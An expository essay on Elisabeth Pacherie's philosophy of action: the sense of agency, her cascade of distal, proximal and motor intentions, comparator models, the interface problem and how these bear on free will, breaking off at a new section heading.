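# Elisabeth Pacherie on the sense of agency: the parts of intentional action and what they show about free will

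## What the sense of agency is and why it needed analysis

The sense of agency is a person's sense of being the author of an action they are performing. Someone who reaches for a cup feels that they are moving their hand, not just that their hand is moving. Philosophers have written about the will since antiquity, but experiments on this feeling have become common only since the 1990s. In *The phenomenology of action* (2008), the French philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie argued that the feeling is made up of simpler experiences, closely tied to the processes that plan and control movement. Her analysis bears on free will because some scientists have taken errors in the sense of agency as evidence that conscious will does nothing.

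### Raising an arm and having it raised

Pacherie opens her 2025 entry on action in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science by distinguishing what she does from what happens to her. She is acting when she raises her arm to reach a book at the top of the bookcase, but not when her arm rises because someone is lifting her wrist or because of a muscle spasm. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left if we subtract the fact that someone's arm goes up from the fact that they raise it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry treats this question as the classic way to pose the problem.

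Most philosophers of action have looked to the causes of the movement to explain how raising an arm differs from the arm merely rising. But the two cases also feel different, in a way that is easy to misdescribe. When a physiotherapist lifts a patient's arm, the patient does not feel that she is raising it, yet she has no doubt that the arm is hers. She keeps the sense of ownership, which is the sense that a moving body part is one's own regardless of what moves it, but she lacks the sense of agency.

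A sense of agency without a sense of ownership has to be produced in a laboratory. *The Senses of Agency and Ownership* (Braun, Debener and colleagues, 2018) reviews experiments that do this with versions of the rubber hand illusion. In the original version, an experimenter hides the participant's real hand, puts an artificial one in view and strokes both in time, and most participants come to feel that the artificial hand is theirs. A later version replaces the stroking with movement. A small rod joins the participant's index finger to the finger of an artificial hand above it, so that the fingers move together. The experimenters varied whether the participant or the experimenter moved the finger, and whether the artificial hand lay in line with the real one. Ownership depended mainly on the alignment of the hands, and agency mainly on who moved the finger. Participants could therefore feel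 in control of a hand that did not feel like theirs. The separation was not complete, since each feeling strengthened the other a little when both were present. A second study found the same pattern.

Researchers in this field use the same terms for different things. Pacherie points out that the neuropsychologist Chris Frith uses "ownership" for what she calls the sense of agency, and keeps "agency" for the experience of one's movement causing its effect. A reader who doesn't know this will mistake differences in terminology for disagreements.

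The feeling can also be wrong. Haggard (2026), in *Sense of Agency*, distinguishes the fact of agency (who did what), the sense of agency, and the judgment about who did it. People sometimes feel that they have done things they have not, and sometimes do things without feeling responsible for the outcome. Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, recalls a sociologist who watched cab drivers in St. Louis play dice in the 1960s. The drivers threw hard when they needed a high number and gently when they needed a low one. Moore takes this as an exaggerated sense of agency, though the way they threw does not by itself show whether they felt control over the dice or only believed that they had it.

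### The causal theory of action

The most widely held answer to Wittgenstein's question is the causal theory of action, on which a movement counts as an action because of its psychological cause. When a person reaches up for a book, their arm rises because they want the book and believe that reaching will get it. No such desire and belief explain the movement if somebody else lifts the arm.

Donald Davidson gave the causal theory of action its modern form in 1963, arguing against philosophers who held that reasons make an action intelligible without causing it. His main argument concerns people who have more than one reason to act. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Larry goes to Gus the barber. He wants a haircut and also a bottle of cream soda, which he believes Gus can supply. Either desire would make sense of the trip, but suppose he went for the haircut. Davidson thought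 that only a causal difference could make the haircut, and not the soda, the reason he went. Some opponents reply that it is enough that Larry would have gone even if Gus had had no soda, and would have stayed at home if he had not needed a haircut. They deny that this pattern depends on causes in Larry's mind.

Davidson himself raised a harder problem. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and knows he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally. A common solution is to require that the mental state keep guiding the movement until it ends. The climber's movement fails this test because his hands would not have adjusted if the rope had been sticky.

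Michael Bratman and others also treated intentions as distinct from desires and beliefs. A person may want clean teeth and believe that a dentist would clean them, but she won't go to the dentist until she intends to. Pacherie builds on both changes, starting from intentions that persist and guide the action as it happens.

Pacherie does not think that the causal theory covers everything, and in her 2025 entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science she reports broad agreement that it cannot unify all kinds of action. It seems made for bodily movements and leaves out mental actions such as doing arithmetic in one's head. Many human actions are habitual or impulsive, and a cat that pounces on a mouse is surely acting on purpose, whether or not it has an intention with sentence-like content. Her short book *Agency* (2026) starts from the same complaint and works up from simpler forms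 of behaviour to conscious agency.

According to the causal theory, people can act without being aware of what causes their actions. Davidson considered a cook who adds spice to a stew to improve the taste. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry relates, Davidson required only that the cook would have reasoned from that aim had he been aware of it at the time. The theory therefore leaves unexplained why acting should feel like anything. Most people, however, assume that their conscious intentions make a difference to what they do, and scientists attacked this assumption.

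### Why the subject revived

Pacherie came to the study of action through the sciences of the mind. She told Derchi, in *Conversation with Elisabeth Pacherie* (2019), that her studies in France had focused heavily on the history of philosophy. A year at Princeton under Gilbert Harman introduced her to both the philosophy of mind and cognitive science, and she then spent a year at Stanford. Back in Paris, she wrote a doctorate with Joëlle Proust on how to explain in natural terms that mental states are about things. She met Marc Jeannerod, a founder of the cognitive neuroscience of action, through Proust in the early 1990s. She said his work helped her see how one might bridge the gap between intentions and the physiology of muscle contraction. She has stayed in Paris, at the Institut Jean Nicod, and still holds that philosophers make progress on such questions by working closely with empirical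 science.

In 2008, Pacherie found it surprising that philosophers of action and of consciousness had until very recently paid so little attention to what acting is like. She traced the revival of interest to two challenges. Benjamin Libet had recorded brain activity that began before people reported an urge to move, and Daniel Wegner had argued, in work published from 1999 onwards, that the experience of conscious will is an illusion. Tim Bayne and Neil Levy called the resulting view, that conscious will does not cause our actions, will-scepticism.

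Pacherie replied that newer findings suggested will-scepticism may rest in part on "too simplistic a view" of the experience of agency. Researchers had proposed many distinctions, and she listed thirteen, including awareness of a goal, awareness of movements, the senses of mental and of physical effort, the experience of authorship and the experience of freedom. Nobody had made clear how these were related, which could occur without others, or whether some were more basic.

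If the experience of will is one simple thing, a demonstration that it sometimes misfires or comes too late counts against the whole of it. If it has parts, the sceptic has to specify which part misfired and provide separate demonstrations for the others. But a sceptic could accept all the parts and still maintain that none of them helps cause action, because a complicated feeling may have as little effect as a simple one. At the end of the paper, Pacherie admitted that she had said "next to nothing" about the causal role of these experiences, and claimed only that her approach keeps such a role possible.

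### Will-scepticism and the older problem of free will

Will-scepticism is easy to confuse with the traditional worry about free will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Free Will* (2002) explains that "free will" is the standard name for "a significant kind of control over one's actions". Philosophers usually take moral responsibility to require this control. Determinism is the thesis that the remote past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens afterwards. Compatibilists hold that free will is consistent with determinism, and incompatibilists deny this. Libertarians are incompatibilists who hold that people have free will, and who must therefore hold that determinism is false.

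The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Compatibilism* (2004) sets out two main lines of argument for incompatibilism. The first is that if the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future, nobody could ever have done otherwise. The second is that if conditions before a woman's birth were already sufficient for everything she does, she is not the ultimate source of any of it. Compatibilists have answered in several ways. Thomas Hobbes took freedom to be the absence of obstacles to doing what one wants, which many people could have in a deterministic world. Critics object that a person who is hallucinating may also do what she wants unhindered, though hardly of her own free will.

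Neither incompatibilist argument involves consciousness. Conscious intentions could be among the causes through which the past produces people's actions in a deterministic world, and they could have no effect on actions in an indeterministic one. A compatibilist therefore cannot dismiss Libet and Wegner just because she thinks freedom is compatible with determinism. If her account of freedom requires conscious decisions to produce actions, evidence that they do not would be as damaging to her as to a libertarian.

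### How to test a taxonomy of feelings

Pacherie tests a proposed list of the feelings involved in action by looking for dissociations, cases in which one component is present and another is absent. Her main example comes from people with schizophrenia who have delusions of control. Such a patient may know that her fingers are picking up a pen but deny that she is the one doing it. She still has awareness of action, meaning awareness of what she is doing and how, but has lost her sense of agency. The two are therefore different experiences, and awareness of action is not enough to produce the sense of agency.

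A single dissociation, in which one experience occurs without another, shows that the first does not require the second, but leaves open whether the second requires the first. Pacherie respects this limit when she discusses the sense of intentional causation, which is the sense that one's intention causes the action, or that one's movement causes its effect. Frith had suggested that a patient with delusions of control might strongly feel the link between a movement and its effect while lacking any sense of being the author. Pacherie remarked that it was unclear whether someone could feel like the author of an action without experiencing intentional causation. If this never happens, the sense of intentional causation is necessary for the sense of agency, though not sufficient. To show that neither of two experiences requires the other, a researcher must find a double dissociation, in which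 each occurs without the other, as in the experiments with the artificial hand.

The lack of a known case is weak evidence until people have looked hard for one. Two measurements can also differ even if both track a single feeling. If one questionnaire item is harder to answer than another, a slight weakening of that feeling might change the answers to only one of them.

Asking people about the sense of agency is the obvious way to study it, but a difficult one. Bayne, in *The Phenomenology of Agency*, takes as his motto David Hume's remark that we are conscious at every moment of our bodies obeying our will, but experimenters have found the experience more elusive. Moore notes that it is faint in everyday action, and a person who has just pressed a button alone in a room will find "Did you do that?" a bizarre question. Researchers therefore create doubt. In one experiment Moore describes,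 participants tapped with a gloved hand they could not see while watching a delayed video of it. They believed the hand on the screen might at any moment be the experimenter's. It was always their own, yet they kept switching between judging it theirs and judging it the experimenter's. Such answers show how people judge when they are unsure, which may differ from how acting feels when they have no doubt.

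Reports about causes are even more doubtful. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected studies in which people gave reasons for their behaviour that could not have been the real ones. They concluded that such reports rest on self-interpretation rather than direct access to the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions serious criticisms of their methods, and Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people often name the true causes. Even so, a sincere report that "my intention made me do it" is evidence about an experience and does not establish that the intention had any effect.

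Indirect measures don't ask participants about agency. People tend to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they were, which is called temporal binding. They also perceive touches they produce themselves as weaker, which is one reason people can't tickle themselves. A participant judging the time of a tone has little opportunity to give the answer about agency that the experimenter hopes for. These measures can show that the brain treats voluntary and involuntary movements differently, but they are evidence about the feeling of agency only if they vary with it. This is disputed, since Braun and colleagues cite researchers who attribute temporal binding to the perception of causes in general.

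Some patients report having one component of the sense of agency without another, which healthy people rarely or never report. After damage to the medial frontal lobe, for example, some people have an "anarchic" hand that reaches for nearby objects while they experience its movements as involuntary. A single well-described case can refute the claim that two components always go together. But the evidence is still a self-report, and when a patient has a delusion, it is hard to distinguish what she feels from how she explains it.

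Surveys that ask people whether someone in a deterministic world could act freely may reveal what they mean by "free will" and which experiences they connect with it, but the answers cannot settle whether anyone has free will.

Pacherie's evidence comes from experiments and patients, and her main papers are about the experience of acting. They offer no theory of free will, a subject she told Derchi she had tried all her life to avoid. Her 2008 list includes the experience of freedom, but freedom has no place in her classification of the items. She divides them between awareness of action and the sense of agency, and divides the sense of agency into senses of intentional causation, initiation and control. Anyone who draws conclusions about free will from her scheme has to add premises she did not supply.

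## Three levels of intention, from plan to movement

Pacherie traces the feelings involved in acting to the processes that plan and control action, so her classification of the feelings depends on her account of those processes, a theory of intentions. She developed this theory by correcting earlier ones, which had divided intentions into two kinds.

### Theories with two kinds of intention

A woman can intend on Monday to phone her sister on Friday, and on Friday she can intend to press the call button now. John Searle called these a prior intention and an intention in action. Michael Bratman distinguished future-directed from present-directed intentions, and Alfred Mele distinguished distal from proximal ones.

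Pacherie (2000), in *The content of intentions*, explains that the distinction solved some problems for the causal theory of action. Searle imagined himself sitting in a chair, thinking about a philosophical problem, and suddenly getting up to pace. He formed no intention to pace beforehand, but on his theory the pacing is still an action because an intention in action causes the movement and guides it until it ends. The climber whose nerves loosen his grip on the rope does not act, because no intention in action comes between his thought and the loosening. But Searle's theory still needed an account of how a prior intention connects with an intention in action. If a man plans to raise his arm at noon and his arm goes up at noon, the theory has to explain what makes this the execution of his plan and not a coincidence.

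By the 1990s philosophers had credited intentions with seven functions. *Towards a dynamic theory of intentions* (Pacherie, 2006) sorts them by when they operate. Before the action begins, an intention ends deliberation about what to do, prompts reasoning about how to do it, and coordinates the plan with the agent's other projects and with other people. When it is time to act, an intention starts, sustains and guides the movement and monitors its progress. Theories with two kinds of intention gave the three planning functions to the earlier intention and the four executive functions to the later one.

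In 2008 Pacherie objected to two assumptions, often unstated, that usually came with this division. One is that the earlier intention has no further role once the later one exists. The other is that only the later intention guides and monitors the action. She proposed three levels of intention, all of which stay active while the person acts. She took the terms "distal" and "proximal" from Mele because she thought the rival terms were more likely to suggest that the intentions differ only in timing.

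Her own earlier view was closer to the one she was criticising. In 2006 Pacherie described the distal intention, which she then called an F-intention, as separate in time from the action, and said it was the proximal intention that kept the action in line with the agent's values. In the 2008 version, she added the claim that the plan itself continues to control what the person does.

### The plan: D-intentions

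A woman is writing at her desk on a hot afternoon. She is thirsty, so she forms a D-intention to get a glass of water from the kitchen when she reaches the end of the page.

She formed her plan in two stages. She chose an end, water rather than coffee, and then worked out the means: walk to the kitchen, find a clean glass, fill it at the tap. The stages overlap, since people give up attractive ends they see no way of reaching. Her plan also has to be consistent. Its steps must fit together, it must agree with her beliefs (that the tap works, for instance), and it must leave room for her other plans, such as a phone call at three.

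Pacherie infers the format of D-intentions from these requirements. To check a plan against her beliefs and her other plans, a person must be able to draw inferences from one to another. States can figure in such inferences only if they share concepts, so D-intentions must have conceptual content. For Pacherie, consistency is a standard that plans ought to meet, though people often fall short of it because they are weak-willed or carried away by emotion. A state can be subject to that standard only if it is the kind of state that could meet it.

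A D-intention may concern the next hour or the years after retirement. Because it reaches so far ahead, it is usually vague. The woman intends to drink from a clean glass without having a particular one in mind, and she trusts herself to fill in the details later. She could instead form what the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer calls an "implementation intention", an if-then plan such as "if I reach the end of the page, I will get up and go to the kitchen". Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019), in *Intentions*, report ample evidence that people who form such plans are more likely to achieve their goals. According to Gollwitzer, this is because the expected cue sets off the behaviour automatically. Relying on a cue is also risky, because the cue may never occur, or it may set off the action after something else has made the action a bad idea.

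Once the woman gets up, her D-intention provides what Pacherie calls rational control. Following Filip Buekens and two colleagues, she distinguishes two forms of it. Tracking control means making sure that each step has succeeded before going on to the next, and changing the plan if it has not. If the woman finds no clean glass, she washes a dirty one or takes a mug. Collateral control concerns side effects. If her baby is asleep next to the kitchen and the pipes are noisy, she may pour water from a bottle in the fridge, or stay thirsty for a while. She changes her plan even though it would get her the water, because she cares more about keeping the baby asleep.

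This is a good reason to think that the plan does not lapse when the movement starts. Someone whose only intention was to turn on this tap now could notice that it was stiff, but she would have no reason to compare the noise of the pipes with the purpose of the whole trip.

### The decision to act now: P-intentions

When the woman reaches the end of the page, she forms the intention to get up now. To form this P-intention, she has to choose the moment and fit her plan to the situation as she perceives it, drawing on the plan, what she sees and her memory of the movements she can make. The resulting intention has what philosophers call indexical content, which refers to particular things as the words "this" and "that" do. She had planned to use a clean glass, and she now intends to pick up that glass, on the left of the draining board. Pacherie gives the example of a trip to the hairdresser,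 which she could plan days ahead without knowing which bus she would take, because the best bus depends on where she is when the time comes.

While the action continues, the P-intention provides situational control. This again includes tracking and collateral control, but only over the immediate goal and the scene in view. The woman watches the water rise and turns off the tap before it spills, which is tracking control. She lifts her elbow to keep her sleeve out of the butter, which is collateral control. She can make both adjustments without thinking about why she wanted water or what else she has to do that afternoon.

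P-intentions work at the speed of explicit perception and thought. This is fast enough for filling a glass, but a tennis player has very little time to decide how to return a serve, and a pianist has to keep to the tempo of the piece. Conscious control over an action therefore varies with its pace. It also varies with practice, because new or difficult actions need much closer attention than familiar ones.

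### The movement: M-intentions

The intention to pick up that glass leaves open how wide the woman's fingers should spread and when they should begin to close. An M-intention specifies these details. It consists of what neuroscientists call a motor representation, which has a different format from a thought or a visual experience. It represents the glass's position in terms of the movements needed to reach it, and its shape and size in terms of a type of grip. It reflects the mechanics of the body, so that the arm avoids awkward positions. It also depends on what the person will do next, since people grip a cup differently to drink from it than to turn it upside down.

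Before an M-intention forms, several movements compete. Objects tend to activate the movements that suit them even in someone who has no intention of acting, so a full draining board activates many possible reaches in the woman at once. Her P-intention strengthens one of them. Pacherie adopts John Campbell's suggestion that location links the intention to the movement. The woman attends to the glass and is aware of where it is, and her motor system targets the object at that place. Without a P-intention, the most strongly activated movement occurs, through a process the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice called contention scheduling.

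During the reach, the M-intention provides motor control, setting the exact force and timing of the movement and making small corrections as it unfolds. This happens too quickly for people to be aware of it. For example, when a target jumps during a reach, people can correct their movement without noticing the jump or the correction.

Motor control is also partly isolated from what a person knows. In 2006 Pacherie used the example of someone who presses gently on her eyeball through the lid. The world seems to move, although she knows that only her eye is moving. When she moves the eye with its own muscles, the world seems to stay still because her brain has predicted the shift of the image. Her brain does not use what she knows about her finger to make the same prediction. A man with mistaken beliefs about which muscles raise his arm also still raises it normally. The isolation cannot be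 complete, because otherwise no one could move an arm by deciding to.

### How the levels fit together

Pacherie calls this arrangement an intentional cascade. The D-intention causes the P-intention, which causes the M-intention, and each provides more detail than the one before. All three then operate together.

The three intentions have different contents, so it is not obvious why they count as stages of one action. Pacherie answers that each intention takes its goal from the one before. In her example, she intends to get rid of the armchair she inherited from her uncle. Nobody can see that a chair came from an uncle, so when she acts she has to identify it in some other way, perhaps as the red armchair next to the fireplace. Her P-intention carries out her D-intention only because she judges that these are the same chair. Her P-intention and M-intention must also concern the same chair,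 but here she makes no judgment. The motor system cannot use the chair's color and locates its target by the chair's position. Pacherie believes that links of this kind are built into the motor system.

In the kitchen, the woman judges that the glass on the left is clean, and her hand moves to the object in that place. If the glass is dirty, her plan fails even though her reach succeeds. Each level can fail in its own way, which is one practical reason for distinguishing them.

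Many actions do not involve the whole cascade. When a colleague suggests lunch at noon, Pacherie may think for a moment and then go, and there is no use in distinguishing her plan from her decision to act now. She may also reach for her cigarettes while struggling with a sentence, without even a P-intention, because seeing the packet is enough to trigger the movement. If she notices what she is doing and decides to carry on, a P-intention begins to control an action that it did not start. The woman at the desk would skip levels in the same way if she drank from a glass beside her keyboard while reading.

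Pacherie builds her definitions of action on these cases. A minimal action is a bodily movement together with the M-intention that causes and guides it. An intentional action is a minimal action together with the P-intention that causes and guides it. Only D-intentions fit the traditional picture of an intention as a state separate from the action it causes. She is developing Harry Frankfurt's idea that people guide their movements as they act. This guidance cannot consist of further actions, since they would need guidance too, and so on without end. Pacherie avoids the regress by identifying the most basic guidance with motor control, which happens in a person and is not a further action.

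The smoker who notices her cigarette and carries on does not quite fit the definition of intentional action. Her P-intention guides the rest of the movement but did not cause it to begin. The definition covers her case if "causes" includes keeping a movement going, and Pacherie's description of the case suggests she would accept this.

The definitions also offer an answer to the problem of deviant causes. In an example Mylopoulos and Pacherie discuss, John intends to kneel and propose marriage, but he is so overcome when he reaches his beloved that his legs give way and he sinks to his knees. His intention caused the movement he intended, yet he did not perform the action of kneeling. Mylopoulos and Pacherie suggest that in many such cases the causal chain contains no M-intention. In John's case, no motor representation of kneeling guided his movement.

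They are right to say "many" cases, not "all". Suppose John's emotion had directly activated the motor representation for kneeling. His descent would be smooth and well controlled, and would count as a minimal action. Whether he knelt intentionally would depend on whether his P-intention guided the movement, so a full solution has to explain what it is for a P-intention to guide a motor representation. The interface problem, discussed below, concerns the same relation.

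### Inverse models, forward models and comparators

An internal model simulates some aspect of the body or the world. Engineers developed the idea for controlling machines, and neuroscientists later found evidence that people control their movements in a similar way. Pacherie relies on two types of internal model.

An inverse model computes motor commands that should achieve a desired state, given the present state of the body and its surroundings. When the woman reaches for the glass, the desired state is her hand closed around it. Her motor system sends the commands to her muscles and a copy of them, called the efference copy, to a forward model. The forward model predicts what the commands will bring about, including what she will see and feel.

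The system now has a desired state, a predicted state and, slightly later, sensory information about the actual state. A comparator takes two of these and signals any difference. Each of the three possible comparisons has its own use.

- **Desired and predicted.** Signals from the eyes and limbs take time to arrive, and a system that waited for them would make fast movements jerky and inaccurate. If the forward model predicts that the hand will stop short, an error signal goes to the inverse model, which can change the commands before anything has gone wrong. The comparison does not even require a movement, so a person can also use it to rehearse an action in her head or to choose between possible actions.
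- **Predicted and actual.** A mismatch shows that the forward model needs adjusting. The comparison also helps to separate sensations that come from the person's own movement from those that come from changes in the world.
- **Desired and actual.** A mismatch shows that the movement missed its goal. The system uses it to improve the inverse model, so this comparison matters most for learning.

A simple case shows how the comparisons are related. Suppose the glass is 30 centimetres away, the commands will carry the woman's hand only 28 centimetres, and she is moving too fast to correct them. Her sleeve then catches on a drawer and her hand stops at 25. The desired position differs from the predicted one by 2 centimetres and the predicted from the actual by 3, and the total miss is 5. If *d*, *p* and *a* stand for the desired, predicted and actual positions, then

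*d* − *a* = (*d* − *p*) + (*p* − *a*).

Either a poor command or an unexpected snag could have caused the whole 5-centimetre miss, so its size does not show which was responsible. Telling them apart requires a prediction. The two errors can also cancel out. If the commands would have left her hand 2 centimetres short but somebody bumped her arm forward by 2 centimetres, she would reach the glass even though the movement had not gone as predicted. Because a movement can achieve its goal without matching the prediction, anyone who explains the sense of agency by comparators has to say which of the two matters.

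### From motor control to the whole cascade

Scientists have applied this scheme mainly to the details of movement, which belong to M-intentions. Pacherie extends it to all three levels. At the level of D-intentions, she suggests, a person uses her general understanding of physical things and other people, any specialised knowledge she has, and a model of her own values and policies. Reasoning from a goal to the means of achieving it serves as an inverse model, and working out the consequences of those means serves as a forward model. Before the woman gets up, she may foresee that she will miss her three o'clock call and decide to wait, having compared a predicted state with a desired one. At the level of P-intentions, the models combine the plan with what she perceives, as when she sees that her elbow is about to knock over a jar.

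Pacherie acknowledges that the contents, formats and computations at the top level are "obviously rather different" from those at the bottom. D-intentions involve comparisons between propositions, and M-intentions involve comparisons between continuous quantities. Her argument for extending the comparator model to the higher levels is modest. She says that there is no good reason not to extend it, and that doing so is highly plausible for P-intentions. She cites no experiment showing that planning uses a comparator.

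The difference in format affects what an error signal can do. If a hand is heading 2 centimetres to the left of a glass, the error has a size and a direction, and the system can turn it fairly directly into a correction. If the woman expected a clean glass and finds none, she learns from the mismatch only that the plan has failed, and she still has to think of the mug herself. Moreover, almost any creature that makes plans must work out means, foresee consequences and notice when things go wrong. Saying that a planner has inverse models, forward models and comparators in this broad sense describes what planning achieves but does not explain how the brain does it.

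For motor control, the scheme is a proposed mechanism with considerable evidence. For D-intentions it is closer to an analogy, and for P-intentions it is somewhere in between. Pacherie also proposes that control passes from the M-intention to the P-intention when errors grow too large for automatic correction, and then to the D-intention when conscious adjustments fail as well, so that the person revises her plan. This implies that people should begin to correct a movement deliberately once the error passes a certain size, which is roughly what happens when experimenters distort the lines that people see themselves drawing. The finding supports a link between the two lower levels, though it does not show that both have the same sort of comparator. An explanation of a feeling by a mismatch at the level of plans is less well supported than one that relies on motor control.

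### Are M-intentions really intentions?

People normally know what they intend and can reason about it, but neither seems true of the representation that sets the spread of a person's fingers. Pacherie replied in 2008 that M-intentions still share three central features with other intentions. They represent goals and the means to them, they cause what they represent, and they succeed when the world comes to match them, whereas a belief succeeds when it matches the world. Mylopoulos and Pacherie later explained that they do not simply call M-intentions motor representations because people also form motor representations when they imagine acting or watch someone else act. Only those whose function is to bring about the movement count as M-intentions.

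Brozzo raises a more detailed objection in *Motor Intentions*. She argues that some M-intentions violate constraints that any intention should meet. As Mylopoulos and Pacherie describe these constraints, a person should be able to become conscious of an intention and connect it with her beliefs and other attitudes, both of which are necessary for her intentions to be consistent with one another. Brozzo proposes a different category, motor intentions, which meet the constraints and still describe an action in as much detail as some motor representations do.

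Conscious access is the hardest constraint to assess. Imagined movements match real ones in fine details such as timing, so a person who imagines reaching for a glass may be conscious of the representation that would guide the reach. Mylopoulos and Pacherie reply that she may be conscious only of how the movement would feel, not of the representation that produces this feeling. They think the evidence suggests that she has no access to that representation during an actual reach.

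They reply that M-intentions meet the consistency standard indirectly. A P-intention limits which M-intentions can form, and the three levels of control normally detect and reduce conflicts that arise later. They also doubt that Brozzo's motor intentions differ from what Pacherie already calls P-intentions.

The reply works well for the woman reaching for her glass, because a P-intention has shaped her movement from the beginning, but less well for the absent-minded smoker. Suppose the smoker decided last week to quit. Her hand now goes to the packet without any P-intention to restrain it, perhaps every time she reads something difficult. Her behaviour then regularly conflicts with her D-intention until she notices. Mylopoulos and Pacherie claim that the structure of their model rules out systematic inconsistencies, but a habit can be systematic. They could answer that control is restored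 once she notices, which is true but weaker than their claim.

Mylopoulos and Pacherie accept that their use of the word "intention" departs from tradition, and ask whether this matters beyond terminology. Perhaps it matters little for their theory of action, but it matters a great deal in debates about the will. If M-intentions are intentions, it is easy to show that intentions cause actions, since nobody doubts that motor commands move the body. But a sceptic about the will denies only that conscious intentions cause actions, and can accept everything Pacherie says about M-intentions. The dispute with the sceptic is therefore about P-intentions and D-intentions.

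### The interface problem

Stephen Butterfill and Corrado Sinigaglia deny that motor representations are intentions, because motor representations cannot serve as premises or conclusions in practical reasoning. A person can reason from her intention to drink and her belief that the glass is dirty, but not from a pattern of joint angles. A P-intention is propositional, like a sentence, while an M-intention has a motor format. In 2014 Butterfill and Sinigaglia argued that this difference creates a puzzle, which they called the interface problem. When a person intends to pick up a glass, she forms a motor representation of picking it up, not of waving, and this match can hardly be luck, even though the two formats differ.

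Propositions and motor representations have different formats, but they could work together if some process translated the first into the second. Butterfill and Sinigaglia objected that nobody knows anything about such a process, and they looked for an answer that doesn't require one.

The problem is less hard than it can look, because a P-intention more plausibly biases the M-intention than determines it. Mylopoulos and Pacherie adopt this distinction between biasing and determining a lower-level intention from Daniel Burnston. To determine the M-intention, the P-intention's content, together with background conditions, would have to fix every detail of the movement. This is implausible because the intention to pick up a cup is compatible with many grips, forces and angles, and the right ones depend on the cup's size, shape, position and material. A P-intention that biases the outcome makes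 some movements likelier than others, while perception and context settle the rest. In Wayne Wu's account, which could explain how this happens, an intention directs attention to the relevant object, and the information that attention selects then helps to set the details of the movement.

With biasing, a P-intention has to specify less, but it still has to favour reaching over waving. Mylopoulos and Pacherie discuss three explanations of how it does this.

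Butterfill and Sinigaglia's own answer appeals to pointing. Someone giving directions can say "follow that route" while pointing to a line on a map. The speaker doesn't have to describe the route, because "that" refers to it by way of the line. In the same way, they suggest, a P-intention may have the content "do that", where "that" refers to an outcome by way of a motor representation of it. Mylopoulos and Pacherie object that the speaker has to know which line to point to. A P-intention would likewise have to pick out the correct motor representation, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

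Mylopoulos and Pacherie's 2017 alternative combines executable action concepts with motor schemas. A person acquires an executable concept of an action by performing it herself. A figure skating fan may have a concept of a triple salchow from watching others, but she has no executable concept of it unless she can do the jump. A motor schema is a stable outline of a type of movement with some of its values left open. A schema for reaching might leave open the distance from hand to target, the speed of approach, and the angles of the elbow and upper arm. Through practice, a person comes to associate each executable concept with a schema. When the concept occurs in a P-intention, it activates the schema, and perception and attention then help fill in the open values to produce a complete M-intention. Burnston classified this as a theory on which intentions determine movements, but as Mylopoulos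 and Pacherie point out, the open values make it a theory of biasing.

Joshua Shepherd objected that this account leaves too many details unspecified. He proposed that some intentions have both a propositional format for reasoning and a motor format for controlling movement. His evidence comes from experiments in which people reach for a target without seeing their arm, while a screen gives them false feedback about its path. Their movements gradually drift to compensate. If they deliberately aim at a neighbouring target instead, their errors disappear at first, but then the drift starts again, relative to their new aim. Shepherd concluded that the conscious intention had set the point around which unconscious learning took place. Mylopoulos and Pacherie replied that this shows close coordination between intentions and the motor system, which one would also expect if the two had different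 formats and worked well together. They added that Shepherd allows that learned links between concepts and schemas could explain some cases, and they left the choice between the proposals open.

Of the three accounts, the motor schema account explains most about familiar actions. Learning is a well-understood way for one thing to reliably cause another that it does not resemble, as when a red light makes drivers brake. But the account still has difficulty with new actions and with the manner of an action. Someone who picks up chopsticks for the first time has no executable concept of eating with them. She presumably starts from concepts she does have, such as holding a pen or pinching something between her fingers, but the account must then explain how she combines them. The woman with the sleeping baby intends to put her glass down quietly. Her schema for putting things down leaves speed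 and force open, and the thought "quietly" has to lower both. Attending to the table can give the movement a target but cannot make it gentle. If she has often put glasses down quietly, a learned association may again be enough. If she has not, the account still has to explain, on a smaller scale, how a concept affects a motor value.

*The skill of translating thought into action* criticizes all these proposals more generally for staying too close to Butterfill and Sinigaglia's formulation of the problem. That formulation assumes that states with different formats should not be able to interact, and it dismisses translation from the start.

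Research on vision lends some support to this criticism. Pacherie's 2008 account relied on a theory by David Milner and Melvyn Goodale, which sharply separated the visual processing that guides movement from the processing that lets people recognise objects. Their best-known evidence was a patient, DF, who could grasp objects accurately although she could not recognise their shapes. Mylopoulos and Pacherie accept that later findings have blurred the division. One experiment used two popular British brands of matchbox, one 25 per cent larger than the other. The researchers shrank a copy of the larger box to the size of the smaller one. Participants opened their hands wider for this copy than for an ordinary box of the smaller brand, which showed that their knowledge of the brand had affected their grip.

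Anatomical studies also support this. The visual pathway for action appears to have two branches, one that controls grasping in the moment and another that stores knowledge of how to use familiar objects. The second branch connects with the areas that recognise objects, and Mylopoulos and Pacherie suggest that it may hold the motor schemas their theory needs. This is evidence that what people know about an object can influence the details of how they grasp it, so a difference in format cannot be an absolute barrier. It is still unclear how the influence works and how far it extends beyond familiar objects.

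Pacherie's cascade model is still reasonably sound. The interface problem is a gap in her explanation of how P-intentions cause M-intentions, and it gives no reason to doubt that they do. But a sceptic about free will could fairly point out that the gap lies at the step where a conscious decision is supposed to take effect.

### Starting from simpler agents

Pacherie's 2008 definitions start with human intentions and extend the term to motor representations. These count as intentions because they resemble the plans and decisions of adult humans, and the movements they guide therefore count as actions. On this approach, a cat's pounce can count as a minimal action, but only because something in the cat is sufficiently like a human intention.

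*Agency*, which Cambridge University Press scheduled for online publication on 11 May 2026, reverses the order because Pacherie thinks that starting from human intentional action makes simpler forms of agency hard to explain. According to the publisher's summary, she first asks what minimal conditions simple behaviour must meet to count as agency, then turns to conscious agency, and ends with people acting together.

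After this change, the three levels of intention could still describe how planning creatures act, but they would no longer define action itself. It would also matter less whether M-intentions are really intentions, because a movement could count as an action without an intention behind it. The chapter on conscious agency bears more directly on free will. In it, Pacherie examines where people's conscious experiences of acting come from, how reliable they are, and what causal role they may play in shaping action, the question she had left open in 2008.

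## The components of the experience of acting

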